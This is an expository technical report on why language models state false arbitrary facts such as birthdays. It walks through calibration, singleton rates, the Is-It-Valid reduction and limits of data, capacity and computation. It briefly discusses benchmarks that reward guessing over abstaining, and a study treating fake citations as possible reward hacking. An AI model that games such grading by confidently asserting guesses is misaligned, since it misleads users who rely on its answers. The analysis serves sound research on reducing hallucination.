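# Why language models get arbitrary facts wrong: missing data, limited capacity and computational hardness

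## Arbitrary facts and the three limits behind wrong answers

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by sampling from those probabilities, usually one word or word fragment at a time. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a long list of numbers that determines these probabilities. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that the model presents as true.

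For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They ran the test in May 2025 and told the model to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Newer models still have this problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put 4,326 factual questions to four frontier models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). In one condition, they told the models in the prompt that an abstention, meaning an answer such as "I don't know" that makes no factual claim, would earn 75 per cent of the credit. All four models would have scored higher by abstaining on every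 question, which implies that fewer than three in four of the answers they did give were right.

Missing data, limited capacity and computational hardness explain why a language model fails to produce a person's true birthday. It gives a false date anyway largely because of the way developers train and grade models.

### Why a date comes out at all

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers fit the model to a very large body of text. The result, before any further training, is a base model. Pretraining adjusts the parameters so as to lower the cross-entropy loss,

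$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ is the model's own distribution. The loss is high when real text keeps turning up things to which the model gave a low probability.

Suppose the training text gives a stranger's birthday as 1 April, and the model has no information about her. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is 8.5 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 365. Moving half of that probability to "I don't know" raises the loss to 9.5 bits. Abstaining therefore increases the loss wherever the training text states a date. Including some abstentions in the text has a limited effect, because the loss is lowest when the model abstains about as often as the text does, and the questions on which it abstains may not be the ones it cannot answer.

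The even spread is also well calibrated, meaning that the assigned probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. When a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 30 per cent of the time. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a forecaster who gives the annual average every morning is also calibrated, but useless. Similarly, a model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 has accurate probabilities, but when it states one of those dates as a birthday, it is wrong 364 times in 365. The wording can still sound confident, even though the model assigned the date a low probability.

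Kalai and colleagues generalize this by proving a lower bound on a base model's rate of false statements. The worse the model separates valid statements from errors, the higher the bound. Further training encourages some abstention, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with one chance in 365 of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

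### Facts with a rule behind them and facts without

Birthdays are what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from patterns in other data. Their example is a sentence reporting that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a named shop last Tuesday. If the training data don't include the event, a model can't infer from the rest of the data whether it happened. They contrast this with systematic facts such as 572 < 120523. A model can get this comparison right without having been trained on it, because the rule for comparing numbers covers it. The same is true of sums and most spelling.

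Whether a fact is arbitrary depends on the rest of the data. For example, a model can infer someone's birthday from a dated photograph of their birthday party, even if no document states it.

The distinction explains much about which errors to expect, but not everything. Models also get systematic facts wrong, although Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why they should. The language models of 2024 were notorious for inventing the titles of books and articles. Real titles are arbitrary, but they tend to appear in many places on the web, so missing data is a poor explanation for these errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one alternative, since a model's parameters have to encode a great deal besides article titles.

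### One register, three models

A hypothetical register lists the birthdays of a million people. Each date is independent of the others and equally likely to be any of 365 days. One entry gives 1 April as the birthday of Mia Holdner, a name borrowed from an illustration by Kalai and colleagues. Someone asks three models for her birthday, and all three answer "9 October".

Model A's training data don't include her row. The other 999,999 rows contain no information about her date, so any learning method could do no better than guess.

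Model B's training data contain the whole register many times over. The dates come to about 8.5 million bits, but suppose that B's parameters have room for only 2 million bits of them. B then cannot store every date exactly. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* that this kind of shortage is enough to produce false statements. When true facts are rare among the plausible claims and a model retains only a bounded amount of information per fact, it cannot accept a fixed share of the true claims without also accepting some share of the false ones, even if training covered every fact. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) likewise treats finite capacity as a separate limit from having to guess about unseen facts.

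Model C's training data lists every name unencrypted, next to an encrypted copy of the full row. All the rows are encrypted with the same 256-bit key, which appears nowhere in the data. In principle, this is enough to recover Holdner's birthday by trying every key and keeping the one that decrypts all the ciphertexts into rows with matching names. But there are about 10<sup>77</sup> keys to try, and if the cipher is secure, no feasible shortcut exists.

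The three outputs are identical, so we have to identify the cause by what would fix the error, not by the wrong date alone. In this report, the cause of an error is whichever resource (data, capacity or computation) would remove the error if increased alone.

| | More rows from the same source | More parameters | More computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes, once her row arrives | No | No |
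| Model B | No | Yes | No |
| Model C | No, the new rows are encrypted too | No | Only in amounts nobody can supply |

"More data" here has to mean more of the same kind, because adding the key to C's training data would help enormously but would replace the problem with an easier one. C gets a "no" under parameters because training would have to break the cipher to find a parameter setting that answers perfectly. Such a setting exists, since a network with 8.5 million spare bits could hold every decrypted date.

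"Go away" means that the right date replaces the wrong one. All three models could avoid the false statement without extra resources by abstaining, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the 2025 paper, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. It also acknowledges that some questions will remain unanswerable regardless of model size.

Real errors can have more than one cause. If Holdner's row were missing and Model A also had no room left to store it, neither more data nor more capacity alone would fix the error, and an engineer who tried them one at a time would find no cause. In such cases, the engineer has to test combinations of changes.

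### Storage and expressiveness

Capacity covers two limits that are quite different in practice. Storage capacity is the number of bits of factual information that a model's parameters can hold, and Model B does not have enough of it. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory, cites a result by Lu and colleagues (2024) that the capacity for facts rises linearly with model size.

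A model's expressiveness is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its parameters. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it, is not expressive enough to match people to their birthdays. When it completes "Mia Holdner was born on", its prediction depends only on "born on", so it must give everyone in the register the same distribution over dates, however much memory its word tables occupy.

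Both limits belong under one heading because in each case no setting of the parameters gives the right answers. This is obvious from the trigram model's design, and for Model B it follows from counting. There are 365<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible registers, or about 2<sup>8,500,000</sup>, but B's 2 million bits of memory can take only 2<sup>2,000,000</sup> states. So for nearly every register, no state of B's memory reproduces all the dates, and adding more rows or training longer cannot change that.

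A model runs short of storage only when there are too many facts, since any single birthday would fit, but a lack of expressiveness can make it fail on one short question. A storage shortage calls for more parameters, while a lack of expressiveness may call for a different architecture or for letting the model write out intermediate steps. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when they asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one. Although extra steps are a form of computation, this error fits better under capacity than with Model C's, because counting letters is easy and the written steps enlarge the set of functions the model can compute. A problem is computationally hard only when no feasible number of steps would solve it.

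### How this compares with older divisions of error

Learning theory has long divided error into parts, and the three causes overlap with that division without coinciding with it. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare four predictors. The first is the best conceivable one, $f^*$. The next, $f^*_{\mathcal F}$, is the best within the family $\mathcal F$ of functions that the model can represent. Then comes $f_n$, the member of the family that best fits the $n$ training examples, and last $\tilde f_n$, the one that training actually returns. Writing $E(f)$ for the expected error of a predictor, the total shortfall splits (on average over training sets) into three gaps:

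$$E(\tilde f_n) - E(f^*) = \underbrace{E(f^*_{\mathcal F}) - E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{E(f_n) - E(f^*_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{E(\tilde f_n) - E(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Approximation error matches limited capacity fairly well, and estimation error matches missing data, though only loosely. Kalai and colleagues (2026) make both links, connecting poor models with approximation error and absent birthdays with estimation error. The match is loose because estimation error depends on the family of functions as well as the number of examples. In the textbook trade-off, a larger family lowers approximation error but raises estimation error. This trade-off doesn't apply to Holdner's birthday, because without her row, no family of functions of any size can do better than one chance in 365.

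The third term, optimisation error, is a much milder problem than computational hardness, though the two are easy to confuse. Bottou and Bousquet introduce it for a training run that someone deliberately stops early, once the fit to the training data is within a tolerance $\rho$ of the best possible, because the time saved can go into processing more examples. They also analyse well-behaved problems, where the loss has a single minimum. There, stochastic gradient descent (which updates the parameters from one randomly chosen example at a time) needs a number of steps roughly proportional to $1/\rho$, so halving the tolerance roughly doubles the work, which developers can manage. Trying all the keys in Model C takes far more work, because every extra bit in the key doubles it and the key has 256 bits.

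Like Model C, an undertrained model improves with more computation, but the amount it needs is feasible, while the amount Model C needs is not. The optimisation term doesn't distinguish the two cases because it measures only how far training fell short, whether the run stopped a day too soon or faced a search that nobody could finish. It also leaves out questions that are hard to compute when answering, because the framework's time budget covers only training.

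Kalai and colleagues sort the errors of base models into similar categories but with different emphasis. They begin with arbitrary facts, then turn to "poor models", where either the model family cannot represent the concept well, or it can but the trained model is still a bad fit. They mention computational hardness only in a short list of additional factors, with a decryption example much like Model C.

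That scheme has no separate category for Model B. The proof that the bound for arbitrary facts is nearly tight uses a learning procedure that memorises every answer in the training data, which assumes unlimited storage. Model B could go under poor models, since no parameter setting fits the whole register, but that category would then include both birthdays the model lacks the capacity to store and miscounted letters.

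*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) offers a rival taxonomy with four sources: fundamental limits, faulty data, evaluations that reward fabrication, and a trade-off between creativity and factuality. The first category includes both undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in every case, and the finite size of models. Grouping them is unhelpful for repairing errors, because a larger model can store more birthdays but still can't decide an undecidable problem. The paper concludes that hallucination is intrinsic to these models. Kalai and colleagues answer this kind of claim with a counterexample. A question-and-answer database joined to a calculator never hallucinates if it outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The inevitability arguments make a stronger case that there are limits on what a model can answer correctly than that it must state falsehoods.

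Two other factors on the list lie outside the three limits. One is false training data. If the register itself gave Holdner's birthday as 9 October, even a model with ample capacity would reproduce the mistake. The other is distribution shift, a mismatch between the prompts people write and the training text, which may be why some models answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Recall failure, an error on a fact that the model can reproduce in another context, also needs to be treated separately.

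## Why a model that cannot recognise valid answers generates false ones

Kalai and colleagues derive their lower bound by comparing two tasks. In generation, the model writes a response to a prompt. In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier sees a prompt and a response and says whether the response is valid. Generation is in one sense the harder task, because a model that only writes valid responses must in effect have sorted the valid candidates from the false ones. The proof is a reduction, which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another. It converts any language model into an Is-It-Valid classifier and shows that the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's, minus two correction terms.

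### From generator to classifier

For each prompt $c$, the plausible responses divide into a valid set $\mathcal V_c$, which includes "I don't know", and an erroneous set $\mathcal E_c$. If the prompt asks for Mia Holdner's birthday in a fixed format, $\mathcal V_c$ contains 1 April and "I don't know", and $\mathcal E_c$ contains the other 364 dates. The training distribution $p$ contains no errors. This assumption is unrealistic, but it makes the result more striking, because the model errs even though it was trained on no false statements.

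Each item in the Is-It-Valid test is equally likely to be valid or an error. A valid item is a prompt and response drawn from $p$, labelled "+". An error item is a prompt with one of its errors, picked uniformly at random and labelled "−". A classifier that always outputs "−" therefore gets half the items wrong on average, as does one that labels at random.

Applying a threshold to a language model's probabilities turns it into a classifier without further training. Let $K$ be the smallest number of erroneous responses that any prompt has. The classifier labels a response "+" if the model's probability $\hat p(r \mid c)$ for it is above $1/K$, and "−" otherwise. For birthdays $K$ is 364, so a date is labelled "+" if the model gives it a probability above about 0.27 per cent.

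Write $\mathrm{err}$ for the probability that the model generates an error, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. Theorem 1 states that

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |\mathcal V_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal E_c|} \;-\; \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(\mathcal A) - p(\mathcal A)|,$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of prompt-response pairs above the threshold. The factor of two is there because a clueless classifier is wrong on half the items, while a clueless generator can be wrong nearly every time. The ratio is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones (2/364, or about 0.5 per cent, for birthdays). The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model produces above-threshold responses with how often they occur in the training text.

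### The proof

$D$ is the distribution of test items, $\mu(c)$ is the probability of prompt $c$, and $k$ is the largest number of valid responses that any prompt has.

Start with the false responses above the threshold, which the classifier wrongly accepts. Each of them turns up in the test with probability $\mu(c)/2|\mathcal E_c|$, which is at most $\mu(c)/2K$. But the model generates it with probability greater than $\mu(c)/K$, because it is above the threshold. So the model produces these errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test:

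$$\hat p(\mathcal A \setminus \mathcal V) \ge 2D(\mathcal A \setminus \mathcal V).$$

Now take the valid responses at or below the threshold, which the classifier wrongly rejects. Let $\mathcal B$ be the set of all pairs at or below the threshold. Half the test items come from the training text, which is all valid, so wrong rejections make up $p(\mathcal B)/2$ of the test. By the definition of $\delta$, the model's own probability on $\mathcal B$ is at least $p(\mathcal B) - \delta$. Little of that can fall on valid responses, since each prompt has at most $k$ of them and each one in $\mathcal B$ has a probability of at most $1/K$. The rest falls on errors:

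$$\hat p(\mathcal B \setminus \mathcal V) \ge p(\mathcal B) - \delta - \frac{k}{K} = 2D(\mathcal B \cap \mathcal V) - \frac{k}{K} - \delta.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives the theorem.

When a model doesn't know someone's birthday, it can't single out the date stated in the training text, so it nearly always gives that date a probability below the threshold. A calibrated model has to produce responses below the threshold about as often as the training text contains them, and almost all the ones it produces are wrong.

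### Holdner's birthday in numbers

Suppose the training text always gives Holdner's birthday as 1 April. The table applies the theorem to five models that answer the question differently. The ratio term is 0.5 per cent in every row.

| The model's answers | $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ | $\delta$ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 365 dates | 100% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
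| Half "I don't know", half even spread | 100% | 50% | 49.5% | 49.9% |
| Always "I don't know" | 100% | 100% | none | 0 |
| Always 9 October | 100.3% | 100% | none | 100% |
| Half 1 April, half 9 October | 0.3% | 0 | none | 50% |

If the model spreads probability evenly over all 365 dates, each gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The classifier rejects every date, including the true one, so it fails on exactly the half of the test that comes from the training text. No response is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero, and the bound is within a fraction of a percentage point of the model's actual error rate.

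The last two rows show cases where the theorem reveals little about the error rate. A model that always answers "9 October" is wrong every time, but its $\delta$ is so large that the theorem gives no useful bound. The model that has narrowed the birthday down to two dates is well calibrated but still wrong half the time. The bound doesn't reflect this because the test picks wrong dates uniformly at random, and this model can reject 363 of the 364. A low misclassification rate on the Is-It-Valid test therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are right.

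The bound is also uninformative for a true-or-false question, which has only one possible error, so the ratio term is at least one. Kalai and colleagues cover such questions with a separate theorem for multiple choice, in which exactly one response is valid and the model cannot abstain. That theorem has no $\delta$, so it also applies to badly calibrated models. For long answers, the framework counts a response with any falsehood as one error, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with ten.

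### Why training keeps δ small

The theorem would matter much less if base models had a large $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that they should not. Suppose a model gives 70 per cent of its probability to responses above the threshold, while such responses make up only 60 per cent of the training text. Multiply all the above-threshold probabilities by a factor $s$ and rescale everything so that the total is one again. Leaving prompts aside, the cross-entropy loss as a function of $s$ is, up to a constant,

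$$-p(\mathcal A)\ln s + \ln\!\big(s\,\hat p(\mathcal A) + 1 - \hat p(\mathcal A)\big).$$

The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(\mathcal A) - p(\mathcal A)$, which is 0.1 here. Reducing $s$ slightly would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. The absolute value of the slope is $\delta$, so $\delta$ must be zero at any local minimum, provided the model is flexible enough to make this simple kind of adjustment.

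This is a weak form of calibration. It involves only one threshold, whereas the usual measures compare probabilities with outcomes at every level of confidence. It also pools all prompts, so overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. A model can meet the condition without any knowledge, for example by spreading probability evenly over the 365 dates. The theorem is stronger for requiring so little, because the bound applies to more models.

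The empirical support is indirect. Kalai and colleagues reprint two plots from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains the model on rewards for its outputs. The plots measure something related to $\delta$, but not $\delta$ itself, and they cover multiple-choice questions with the options A to D, not questions with hundreds of possible answers. Someone with access to the training data could measure $\delta$ directly by sampling training text and model output and comparing the share of each that is above the threshold.

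### One term for every cause

The proof does not depend on why the classifier fails. It assumes nothing about neural networks or next-word prediction, and Kalai and colleagues also apply it to models that reason or search. Anything that makes valid responses harder to recognise raises $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ and therefore the bound on false statements.

Missing data is the simplest case. When birthdays are missing from the training data, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is close to one half, and a further theorem relates the error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in training. This is a problem of sample complexity, which in learning theory means the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy.

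A weak model enters through the same term. Let $\mathcal G$ be the family of all classifiers that one can make from a given type of model, using any setting of its parameters and any threshold, and let $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$ be the lowest misclassification rate in that family. Since $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ can't be lower than $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$, the theorem gives

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G) - \frac{\max_c |\mathcal V_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal E_c|} - \delta.$$

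More data of the same kind doesn't lower $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$. It also appears in the multiple-choice theorem, which Kalai and colleagues apply to the trigram model. The argument also covers computationally hard problems. If no feasible classifier can tell a true decryption from a random message, a calibrated model that has to decrypt will mostly output wrong messages.

The same generality means the theorem can't identify a cause. Suppose Models A, B and C from the register example all spread their probability evenly over the 365 dates when asked for Holdner's birthday, A because her row is missing, B because it had no room for her date, and C because it can't break the cipher. The inequality involves only the training distribution, the model's probabilities and the set of errors. If those are the same for all three models, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, $\delta$ and the bound are the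 same too.

In a talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala lists sample complexity, poor models and computational complexity as possible reasons for hallucination, and says the theorem lets one trace a hallucination back to its reason. He is right in that the theorem replaces an obscure question (why does the model make things up?) with a familiar one (why does a classifier fail?). To answer the second question, someone still has to change the data, the model or the amount of computation and check whether $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ falls.

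Kalai and colleagues attribute false answers both to a model's inability to retrieve a fact and to rewards for answering rather than abstaining, but they do not separate the two causes empirically. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tries to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real items with unanswerable questions. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds of question, but the honest reply differs between them.

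### Models that escape the bound

The model in the third row of the table avoids all errors in the standard way, by always saying "I don't know", but as a classifier it is no better at picking out the true date than the model that guesses evenly. The theorem still holds because $\delta$ has risen to 100 per cent. As the first three rows show, each percentage point of probability moved from guessed dates to "I don't know" raises $\delta$ by a point and lowers the bound by a point.

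A model can also avoid errors entirely by repeating a randomly chosen document from its error-free training data. Its $\delta$ equals the probability that a fresh document from the same source is not in the training data, at least if the possible errors outnumber the training documents. The goal of pretraining is to match the distribution of the text, and both models avoid falsehoods by failing to do so.

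This is why Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Even a base model would make no errors if it matched the training distribution perfectly, but they argue that this would take a prohibitive amount of data. Later training doesn't have to preserve calibration. In their 2026 follow-up, Kalai and colleagues restate the theorem with the same proof and conclude that an aligned model, meaning one that further training has made reliable, should not hallucinate and "hence should be poorly calibrated".

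Calibration here means agreement with the training text, which states dates where a careful model would abstain. A model that abstains departs from the text, but it can still be right on 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence. Avoiding errors on unrecognisable facts requires a large $\delta$, but a large $\delta$ isn't enough. The model that always answers "9 October" is poorly calibrated and still makes errors.

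In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) ask whether a model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They work in the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, which has no prompts and counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Suppose at most $F$ statements are facts, $U$ statements are absent from the training data, and those $U$ statements are all equally likely to be true given the data. Then each has at most an $F/U$ chance of being a fact, so on average at least $1 - F/U$ of the model's innovation must fall on falsehoods. Since facts are rare among possible statements, this share is close to one. The average is the same whether the model spreads the probability over many statements or puts it all on one.

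That argument doesn't assume calibration, which matters only because a calibrated model with incomplete data must produce new statements. An uncalibrated model can avoid the errors by producing no new statements, as the copying model does. The model that always abstains also avoids them, if "I don't know" occurs in its training data. The model that always answers "9 October" is uncalibrated too, but it still produces new statements and so doesn't avoid the errors.

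The argument relies heavily on assuming that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rule can write new sums and get them right. In a small experiment, Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews. The rate of innovation closely tracked the rate of hallucination as judged by people and by four language models. However, the judges only decided whether a text could be a review, which tests plausibility more than truth. Das and Srivastava also leave open whether the pattern holds for modern language models.

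### Generation in the limit

Another line of theory, which doesn't use probabilities, asks whether a generator can ever stop making errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan started it in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang describe the set-up in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026). An adversary chooses a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must output a valid string that the adversary hasn't yet revealed, and it succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm succeeds for every countable collection (one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), even though working out which language the adversary chose is impossible in general. However, their algorithm may produce only a vanishing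 fraction of the language. Kalai and colleagues interpret this work and a 2025 paper by Kalavasis and colleagues as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or miss some valid ones. Kleinberg and Wei later limited this loss of breadth with an algorithm that covers at least half of the target language for any countable collection, which is the best possible guarantee.

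Panigrahi and colleagues allow errors to continue forever and limit only how often they occur. For every rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate at that error rate but at no lower one. Allowing more errors doesn't always let an algorithm cover more of the language, however. For one of their collections, an algorithm can eventually stop making errors while covering a vanishing fraction of the language, and no algorithm can guarantee more at any error rate. These separations require uncountable collections, which are far from anything a developer would train on. The success guarantees also don't limit when the last error occurs, so they give no error rate for a model trained on a fixed body of text. In this setting the adversary eventually reveals every valid string, including Holdner's row, whereas a real training run ends with some rows still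 missing.

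## Missing data: facts seen once or never

Some rows of the register will be missing from the training data however long a real training run lasts. The data can't be used to work out what those rows contain, but the number of examples that occur exactly once is enough for a good estimate of how often the missing rows will be needed.

### Estimating what the data leave out

Suppose a corpus holds $n$ birthday statements, each drawn independently from the same source. The missing mass is the probability that the next draw concerns someone the corpus doesn't mention. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of the $n$ statements that occur only once. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

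To see why this works, take one statement out of the corpus at random and pretend that it arrived last. It was new on arrival if no other statement repeats it, which is exactly when it is a singleton. The share of singletons is therefore an estimate of how often a statement is new to a corpus of $n-1$ others, and for large $n$ one statement more or less hardly matters. If fact $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected values are

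$$\mathbb E[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n, \qquad \mathbb E[\text{singleton share}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

Averaged over possible corpora of $n$ statements, the estimate and the true missing mass never differ by more than $1/n$, whatever the probabilities are. The gap can be larger in any one corpus, but Kalai and colleagues use a result by McAllester and Ortiz to bound it. With a million statements, the estimate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass at least 99% of the time.

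The estimate gives the total probability of the people missing from the corpus, not how many there are. A missing mass of 0.2 could be split among a million people, or among a hundred million who are each far less likely to come up.

### From missing mass to errors

Kalai and colleagues turn this estimate into a bound on false answers with their Arbitrary Facts model. Each prompt $c$ has a set $\mathcal R_c$ of possible answers. The correct answer, $a_c$, is chosen from this set uniformly at random, independently of the answers to all other prompts. When the prompt appears in the training text, it is followed by $a_c$ with some fixed probability and by "I don't know" otherwise. Each answer has only one wording. The register of birthdays fits this description, with 365 dates in every $\mathcal R_c$.

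A singleton is now a prompt that the training data answer exactly once, leaving aside any "I don't know". The singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples $N$. Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least 99 per cent, every learning algorithm produces a model with

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

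where $K$ is again the size of the smallest set of wrong answers $\mathcal E_c$ and $\delta$ the miscalibration. In the other direction, an efficient algorithm exists whose model is calibrated ($\delta = 0$) and, also with probability at least 99 per cent, satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \;\le\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{\mathrm{sr}}{\max_c|\mathcal E_c|+1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt N}.$$

The lower bound has to cover every possible learning algorithm. Whatever the algorithm, if the training data never include the correct answer to a prompt, the trained model can't depend on that answer. The proof can therefore treat the answer as if it were drawn at random only after training had finished.

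Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data, and the trained model, used as an Is-It-Valid classifier, accepts $k$ of the 365 dates. If the true date is then drawn at random, the classifier rejects it with probability $1 - k/365$ and accepts, on average, a share $k/365$ of the wrong dates. These error rates add up to one for every $k$, so on average the classifier is wrong on half of the test items about this person, however it was trained. Over many such people, random variation averages out, and $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is at least roughly the missing mass. Theorem 1 converts this into a bound on generated errors. Because the missing mass can't be observed, the Good-Turing estimate replaces it with the singleton rate, which can be counted in the corpus.

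Random variation averages out only if no single unseen prompt accounts for much of the text. This is a safe assumption because a common prompt is very unlikely to stay unseen. With a million examples, the proof rules out, with high probability, any unanswered prompt that accounts for more than about 0.002 per cent of the text. The logarithm in the bound comes from this step.

The algorithm behind the upper bound memorises every answer in the training data. For every other prompt, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random, which is wrong 364 times in 365. Its error rate is close to $\mathrm{sr}$, so the singleton rate alone cannot imply a substantially higher lower bound.

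### A singleton rate of 0.2

Kalai and colleagues write that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, one should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. How close the theorem's lower bound comes to that figure depends on the size of the corpus. The table uses a singleton rate of 0.2 and 364 wrong dates per person, which makes the second term of the bound 0.005.

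| Training examples | Finite-sample term | Lower bound on errors | Upper bound for the memorising algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | 0.33 | none | 0.24 |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 − δ | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 − δ | 0.20 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 − δ | 0.20 |

With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the lower bound on the error rate is below zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. With a million examples the bound is only 8 per cent, and it takes roughly a hundred million to bring it close to the 20 per cent in the illustration.

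Much of the 0.12 comes from rounding up in the proof to get a simple formula. The proof allows for two sources of random variation, the gap between the singleton rate and the missing mass (about 0.01 for a million examples) and chance variation on unseen prompts (about 0.03). Adding them directly gives 0.04 and a lower bound of about 0.155 minus δ. For a small corpus, a weak bound isn't evidence that the error rate is low.

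### Which answers go wrong

The 20 per cent illustration can be misread to mean that the model gets the singletons themselves wrong. In their experimental study of the theory, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) call singletons "monofacts" and describe them as "precisely the facts most vulnerable to hallucination".

The theorem doesn't support that description. The memorising algorithm never gets a singleton wrong, yet its error rate is about as high as the singleton rate. All its errors concern people whose birthdays never appear in the data. The singleton rate only estimates how often those people come up.

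Suppose a corpus of a million statements mentions 200,000 people once each, and the other 800,000 statements concern 100,000 better-known people. The singleton rate is 0.2, because the definition divides by the number of statements. But two-thirds of the 300,000 people are singletons, so the phrase "20 per cent of birthday facts" is also imprecise. A calibrated model with a perfect memory gives the right date for all 300,000 people. It is wrong on about 20 per cent of questions because about that share concern people who are not in the corpus.

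A real network may well fail to retain a birthday that appeared only once in its training data. That failure would have a cause such as limited capacity or too little training, not missing data, and the resulting errors would add to those that the singleton rate predicts.

The theorem's predicted error rate is for prompts that come up in the same proportions as in the training text. If users ask about obscure people more often than the text mentions them, the error rate can be much higher than the singleton rate.

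### The 2024 theorem and its exemptions

The singleton rate first entered this literature in the 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala. In its prompt-free setting, which also has no "I don't know", a language model writes documents that each contain at most one factual claim, and the hallucination rate is the share of documents with a false one. With probability at least 99 per cent,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{\mathrm{MF}} - \mathrm{Mis} - 300\,\frac{|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

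$\widehat{\mathrm{MF}}$ is the share of facts in the training sample that occur only once. $\mathrm{Mis}$ is a stricter measure of miscalibration than $\delta$ because it compares the model with the source at many levels of probability instead of at one threshold. The theorem assumes that all statements absent from the training data are equally likely to be true. A relaxed version lets the most likely of them be $r$ times as probable as the average, and multiplies the third term by $r$.

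The last term is only 0.007 for a million documents, so the older bound is much tighter than the newer one in that respect. But birthdays have 364 false dates for every true one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound almost useless. Lowering the confidence to 90 per cent would reduce that term to 0.08. The corresponding term in the 2025 theorem is 0.005. The 2024 theorem is better suited to claims like the one about the tuna sandwich, where the false combinations of person, food, place and day far outnumber the true ones. If half of all posts of that kind occur once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it reports.

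Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound holds separately for each type of fact, with a slightly larger error term. A model's minimum rate of invention can therefore be high for lunches and almost zero for book titles.

The theorem doesn't force a model to make errors about titles, because titles recur. If a fact appears ten times on average in a corpus of a given size, the chance that the corpus misses it is about $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000. Kalai and Vempala argue that academic references recur in this way, since even an uncited paper tends to turn up on CVs, institutional pages and several indexes. Only the newest publications would be an exception. The theorem doesn't force errors about systematic facts either, because it covers only arbitrary ones. A model can still make errors about both.

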